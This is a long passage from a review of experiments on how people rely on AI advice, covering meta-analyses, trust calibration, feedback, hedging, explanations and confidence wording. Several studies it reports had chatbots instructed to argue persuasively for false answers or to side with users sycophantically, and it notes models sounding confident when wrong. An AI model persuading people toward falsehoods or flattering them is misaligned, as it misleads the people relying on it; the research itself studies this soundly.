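Before chatbots, most experiments used static advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so the average person with AI would do better than roughly 74 percent of people without it if scores follow a normal curve. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

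When the AI was better than people at the task, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could have been due to chance.

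Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well people did with it. The AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who know more about a subject are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

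*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version of the earlier review by the same three researchers. It uses AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. By October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the pattern matches the earlier review, even though almost none of the studies overlap.

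In those experiments too, people gained more from an AI that was better than they were. ChatBench likewise found that, among people who could consult the chatbot straight away, GPT-4o's users did better than Llama's in all five subjects. A buyer who knew only the models' AI-alone accuracy would have picked the right one, but would have expected an improvement of 25 points and got 9 or 5. The smaller improvement might have changed the decision if Llama had been much cheaper, or could run on a phone without sending data elsewhere. The medical trial is less encouraging, because GPT-4o's lead in choosing a course of action brought its users no detectable benefit over a search engine.

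### Newer trials

The medical trial and ChatBench both tested models from 2024, and current models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap between model and user performance would grow.

Some newer results are much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 medical students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, and those without it 32.4 percent. In a case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which details of a case matter and have some idea whether a suggested diagnosis fits, so they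 may avoid both losses in the public trial. The result shows that a model can greatly improve the answers of people equipped to use it, but we can infer little from it about patients with no medical training.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to get better information from the public. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some of these four asked the standard questions that doctors learn, and the others asked questions the model chose.

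Breda and colleagues checked the model's diagnoses against those that some participants later reported getting from a doctor or other health professional. They counted the model as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the reported one. The versions that interviewed users were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the one that let users lead. Standard questions and the model's own questions worked about equally well. The model's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

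All five versions used the same underlying model, so testing that model on complete cases would not have revealed the difference between them. But the study addresses only *g*, because it scored the chatbot's diagnosis and not what the user came to believe. Users who receive a better list of five diagnoses still have to decide which to take seriously, and participants in the British trial struggled to do that with two possible diagnoses.

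## Can users tell a reliable model from an unreliable one?

People who can't judge a chatbot's individual answers might still learn from experience how much to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People learned only when they received *external feedback*, meaning information from outside the conversation on whether the chatbot had been right.

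### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, even if that answer was false. Participants didn't know this, though their instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong.

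The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations. A "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" adviser did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" adviser never did. All three agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so how often an adviser agreed did not indicate how reliable it was. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

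| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants followed the helpful adviser far more than the unhelpful one when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference; the unhelpful adviser's 10-point lead in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. Experiment 3 randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback, so the contrast can't be due to differences between the participants in Experiments 1 and 2.

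The 67 percent doesn't show appropriate reliance, because the adviser's final answer in Experiment 3 was always wrong, whatever its record. Participants with the helpful adviser had seen it proved right four times, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer, although participants had on average been 95 percent sure of their own answers. Feedback had taught them how dependable the adviser had been (user calibration), but it couldn't teach them to recognise the adviser's first mistake, which takes discrimination.

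People also learned less from the feedback than they could have. On a two-choice question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the other answer. Yet in Experiment 1, 61 percent of participants still switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer after that adviser had been wrong four times out of four. Some of them were so unsure that they might have switched anyway, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would switch by chance.

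### Noticing errors and trusting anyway

Participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which covered questions they felt confident about, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But in Experiment 2, participants followed the helpful and unhelpful advisers about equally in the final conversation, even though they rated the unhelpful one as wrong more often in a later survey (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

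Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That caution had some basis, because participants who were at least 90 percent confident in an answer were wrong 45 percent of the time. A disagreement was therefore nearly as likely to be their own mistake as the adviser's.

When participants were unsure of their own answer, true and false arguments worked about equally well. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated that a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50 percent confident in their answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90 percent confident. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets is asking about ibuprofen because she doesn't know the answer, so she is probably closer to the less confident group.

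Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. They followed it much less often in the final round (17 percent, compared with 42 percent for conversations), but feedback had a similar effect on them. With feedback, 25 percent followed the helpful hint and 6 percent the unhelpful one, compared with 19 and 16 percent without feedback. In the earlier rounds without feedback, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. Conversation therefore seems to give people some chance to spot a bad argument, but it also makes the adviser more persuasive.

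### High trust from the start

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and relied on it less when feedback exposed its errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All decision-makers received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with the model's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, the model won 83 percent of disagreements and the humans won 50 percent.

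By the fifth conversation, a model with a perfect record won 90 percent of disagreements, while one with a mixed record won 55 percent. Humans with perfect and mixed records won 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A good record may have helped the model a little. On advice that was right about half the time, its success rate rose from 74 percent in a first conversation to 90 percent after four correct answers, but this analysis was exploratory, and the increase was less clear in another version of it.

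The experiment doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than knowledgeable humans, because the human advisers were not experts. A physics teacher might have gained more trust from a good record. Many of the advisers had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the truth, the advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. One explained correctly how a balloon would behave but said that helium "makes it defy gravity".

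Outside the laboratory, many users say that errors haven't changed their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from chatbots. Among those who used chatbots, 49 percent said such answers had left their trust unchanged, 20 percent reported a minor drop and 31 percent a significant one. These figures are self-reported, and unchanged trust may be reasonable for someone who was already sceptical or who uses a chatbot only to polish their writing.

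### How far the results carry over

The exact percentages probably don't apply to everyday use. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes are mostly inadvertent, and it may hedge or back down when a user objects. GPT-4.5 was instructed not to do either, though it sometimes did. When it had to argue, falsely, that a sourdough starter that doubles daily would reach half its day-ten size on day five, it gave up in 54 percent of those conversations. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. The experiments without feedback included only students.

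The advisers also differed far more than competing chatbots usually do. Suppose one chatbot is right 85 percent of the time and another 95 percent. A user who checks five answers from each has a 44 percent chance of finding no errors in the first and a 77 percent chance of finding none in the second. She would need to check about 140 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If people struggle to tell 0 percent accuracy from 100 percent without feedback, they are unlikely to notice a gap of 10 points. A benchmark spares users this checking, which is the best argument for giving them a score.

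### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who can't tell whether an answer is right can decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether access to AI changes how willing people are to decline. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could answer, say they didn't know or leave the question blank. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash got wrong almost every time.

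In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The next three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and gave nothing for "I don't know". In the last of these, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results.

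| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People adopted the AI's wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as on ones where they would have said "I don't know". With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 percent of questions right across these experiments, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. People with AI were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, their average confidence was 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

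Financial incentives helped somewhat. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3). In all three experiments, people with AI got more answers right when they had money at stake. They also said "I don't know" significantly more often in two of the three, but still far less often than people without AI.

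Answering so readily cost people money. In Experiment 4, people with AI and money at stake answered 14 percent of questions correctly and about 79 percent incorrectly, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 4 cents, and anyone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants received no feedback and had no easy way to learn that this model was bad at film trivia. Somebody who has usually found chatbots right about films could reasonably prefer a chatbot's answer to none. Participants may have misjudged the model's reliability rather than what to do with an answer they believed. Still, they must have had some doubts, since a few cents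 were enough to make them consult the model less. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" disappears as completely when the AI is usually right and answering would often be the better choice.

### From a few answers to a whole ability

Even a user who gets feedback on some answers has to guess what that feedback implies about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the *human generalisation function*. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them whether it had answered a different question correctly, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

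For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. For instance, they didn't treat a correct answer about a television comedy as evidence that the model could do arithmetic. They were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also seemed to reason about difficulty as they would with a person. When the model got an easy question right, their expectations for a hard one rose little, but when it got the easy question wrong, those expectations fell.

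Someone who solves one problem can usually solve a similar one, but language models don't always follow this pattern. Llama 2 70B, a large model from 2023, correctly worked out who was playing where after two footballers swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

A more capable model can mislead people more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced (multivariable) calculus but not basic (single-variable) calculus. Suppose a user has ten problems of each kind. She sees that the first model is good only at arithmetic, so she gives it just those ten problems, and it gets them all right. She sees the second model solve advanced problems, assumes it can do the basic ones too, and gives it all thirty.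 It gets 20 right and 10 wrong. She would be better off with the first model if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps.

Vafa and colleagues trained a program on their data to estimate what people would expect of a model, then compared those expectations with the actual results of eight models. For a user who would rely on a model whenever she thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. The smallest models scored between 0.466 and 0.517. For a user who required 99 percent, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

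That reversal is weak evidence against capable models. The gap at 99 percent is only 0.013, the expectations came from a program, and nobody relied on a model. At the 99 percent threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and barely improves when a model gets fewer wrong. GPT-4's errors may have been slightly harder to anticipate, but it made fewer of them. All eight models are now old, and current ones may be uneven in different areas. The calculus example is still a good reason not to assume that a higher average score makes a model safer to use where errors have serious consequences.

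### What people question in real conversations

Researchers tell participants in experiments when to give an answer, but users in an ordinary chat can ask for a source, object or move on. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one, from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to share for research. A language model classified each message. In about three-quarters of cases, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7 percent of those replies, the user either asked the chatbot to support what it had written ("Are you sure?") or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

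The wording of an answer did not predict well whether users would question it. Features such as hedges, disclaimers and links scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted slightly better, at 0.59.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. The most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies had a questioning rate above 70 percent. These highly sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14 percent of conversations) than in writing (5 percent), perhaps because people find out quickly when code doesn't run. Users who had just disputed an answer were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute the next one than users who had just accepted one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, 18.3 points of that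 difference remained, so most of it came from some conversations being more contentious throughout rather than from one dispute leading to another.

Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were right, so users may have questioned wrong answers, correct ones or both. Users who continued without questioning an answer may also have checked it elsewhere. But asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't provide external feedback, because the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. Only 1.3 percent of the answers contained a full web address that a user could have followed.

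### Does it help to be told?

If people can't judge a model's reliability for themselves, someone could tell them how reliable it is. The most direct test would show users a language model's trustworthiness score and record which of its right and wrong answers they accept. None of the experiments on labels and ratings described here did this. Jones and colleagues also noted that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the accuracy that people read about or observed.

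The experiment closest to this question, *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), gave people a choice of ten simulated AI systems, some of them poor. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it over to one of the systems. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, and others saw no information about the systems. The scores helped people avoid poor systems and get better results, though less so when most systems were poor. People who saw scores did not hand over more decisions than people who saw none.

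Another group saw two scores for each system, one for accuracy and one for data quality, which together showed how good the system was. They avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58 percent of decisions, although the good systems were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they did about 20 percent worse than if they had handed over every decision. The ratings helped people choose between systems but did less to persuade them to use a good one. Similarly, the speed-dating participants only partly adjusted to a stated accuracy. Participants handed over each decision without seeing the system's answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether a score helps people reject a wrong answer.

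Other studies measured attitudes. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, with or without a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better labels raised trust, the intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth. People rated products with no label about the same as those with a middling one, so if labels were voluntary, the maker of a bad product would benefit from leaving the label off.

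Simpler certificates have had mixed results. In a survey of 302 people, Scharowski (*Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, 2023) found that a label raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Even the word "trustworthy" may suggest more than a test can support. Dorsch and Deroy (*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, 2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read "trustworthy" judged particular situations no differently, but they saw the technology as more benevolent.

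A certificate could also make people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestation. It reports that certification at first raised trust and reduced vigilance, but that these effects diminished once people had used the system.

Warnings can lower people's trust in a chatbot without detectably changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by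 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on how right they felt or on whether they intended to apologise or make amends, although the results don't rule out a small benefit.

Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether the familiar notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" is limited in the same way. Jones and colleagues had given all their participants a similar warning and told them to think critically. Among participants who got no feedback and were unsure of their answer, 89 percent still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong every time. With no unwarned group for comparison, the experiments can't rule out that the warning helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop most of these participants from following bad advice.

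## How do length, explanations and stated confidence change reliance?

Many users never see a label or a score, but all of them see the answer. A chatbot's answer about ibuprofen may be one line or six paragraphs long, and it may give reasons, include links or begin with "I'm not sure". Each of these cues could make people accept more correct answers, more wrong answers or both. If a cue changes acceptance of correct and wrong answers equally, people rely on the chatbot more or less than before but are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

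### What the model's confidence is, and what users perceive

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can use to see how confident the model is. Chat windows don't usually show these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model's text conveys this confidence to users.

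In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

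The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and people's confidence in the model match the model's accuracy. The researchers calculated a calibration error for each by grouping answers with similar confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaging the differences. If someone is 90 percent confident in a set of answers and 60 percent of them are right, the calibration error is 0.30.

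The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones), while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Most of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt therefore did not reach readers. People also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions.

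### Length

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

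Length could be a useful cue if models wrote more when they were more likely to be right. In this experiment, people responded to length even though the researchers had set it by instruction, so it didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may have made the problem worse, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Another possibility, which the study also didn't test, is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

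### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Each question appeared with each wording about equally often, whatever the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, "I am not sure" counted as a match if the model's confidence was 65 percent or lower, and "I am sure" if it was above 75 percent.

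| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error (lower is better)* | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| *Discrimination (higher is better)* | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
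| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps for all three models. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording actually followed its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. But the benefit doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since people's discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

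With GPT-4o's ordinary explanations, people's calibration (their sense of how often the model was right) was nearly as good as the model's. But they had little idea which answers were right, and their discrimination between right and wrong answers was no better than with the older models.

Matched wording did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets is better placed, because she can ring her pharmacist when an answer seems doubtful.

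### Explanations and sources

Steyvers and colleagues mostly measured confidence, whereas Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

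| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. The increase was larger for correct answers, but the researchers don't report that difference as significant. Sources made reliance more appropriate by raising acceptance of correct answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

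Explanations also made people less inclined to question wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, 28 percent did, about the same as for correct answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source ended with the right answer 37 percent of the time and Theta's wrong answer 63 percent of the time. People who saw links but didn't open them ended with the right answer 24 percent of the time. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more.

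The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants took the mere presence of links as a good sign, and one called their absence "a red flag". Irrelevant or invented links might therefore have made wrong answers more convincing. Biswas and Lin note that, in earlier research, citations could raise trust even when they gave weak support.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. In one, Theta first stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations (69.7 percent compared with 83.3 percent). Some clearly did the arithmetic, but most accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The contradictions occurred naturally and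 on only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

Whether a chatbot should show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often it is right. People who saw only sources accepted fewer wrong answers than people who also saw an explanation, but they accepted fewer correct ones too. If these rates stayed the same at every level of accuracy, people would get more questions right with the explanation when the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 74 of every 100 questions right with the explanation and 69 without it. They would also accept about one more wrong answer per 100 questions with the explanation, which matters if the answer concerns medicine.

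### Do people learn anything from the model's reasoning?

Many newer models write a long intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this text helps people spot mistakes. High-school graduates judged eight answers to hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

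| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, by the simple measure in the last column. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments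 on both sides really help people tell the difference.

In the study, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest for people who saw arguments on both sides (40.9 percent) and highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3 percent). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference this size could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

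These results are more favorable to explanations than those of Kim and colleagues. The participants may have known enough science to find some of the flaws. The wrong answers here were also the model's own mistakes, whereas Theta's wrong explanations came from asking a model why the wrong answer was correct.

Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they felt they understood how it had reached them. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding this, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent of them correctly. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. They found the one-sided argument helpful more often than the real trace (83 percent of the time compared with 56.5 percent), although a different model had written the argument afterwards.

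Explanations don't always make people more confident in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence at between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7, whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

### "I'm not sure, but"

If confident wording makes people more confident, hedging might make them more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began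 with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

People who saw no hedges gave the AI's answer 80.9 percent of the time and got 63.9 percent of the questions right. People who saw first-person hedges gave the AI's answer less often (74.8 percent) and were right more often (72.8 percent). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People with no AI were right 74.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than any group with it, but a more accurate AI might well have changed that.

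The researchers also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. This analysis was exploratory, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

| Group and wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% |

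Both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance of correct and wrong answers, but they lowered acceptance of wrong answers somewhat more. This is surprising because the researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right. The hedges probably prompted people to check the answers elsewhere, which could show them whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others.

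If that is right, a hedge can remind users to check an answer as well as signal that it may be wrong. But hedges placed at random may not work as reminders for long, and participants saw only four each. A user who keeps checking hedged answers and finds them no worse than the rest has good reason to stop checking, like the operator who stops responding to a false alarm.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none), although they rated its ability and integrity about the same. In the terms used for trust in automation, the hedges lowered trust but not perceived trustworthiness. Adding hedges may therefore make a company's users more careful but also reduce their number.

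### Confident wording in five languages

Hedges would be more useful if models used them when they were likely to be wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether models do this. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt.

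When GPT-4o used strong wording such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15 percent of the time on average, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. It was only slightly less accurate when its wording was weaker. The Llama models were about equally accurate however sure they sounded, so users couldn't tell from the wording how likely an answer was to be right.

The models' wording also followed the norms of each language. GPT-4o hedged in 59 percent of its Japanese answers, and used strong wording in 80 percent of its Mandarin answers and 42 percent of its English ones. Hedging in Japanese may therefore reflect politeness more than doubt.

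Readers seem to allow for this. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They used a method called Rel-A.I., in which people see only the opening words of an answer and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 79 percent of the time in Japanese, compared with 66 percent in English, 62 percent in German and 55 percent in French.

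Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the models' error rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident answer that was wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. This had to be true in the experiment because participants didn't see the rest of the answer, but real readers may notice some errors.

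Models rarely express confidence or doubt unless asked, and people rely on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" even more than on answers that open by expressing strong confidence. An answer with no hedge therefore has the same effect as a confident one.

### When the confidence label points the wrong way

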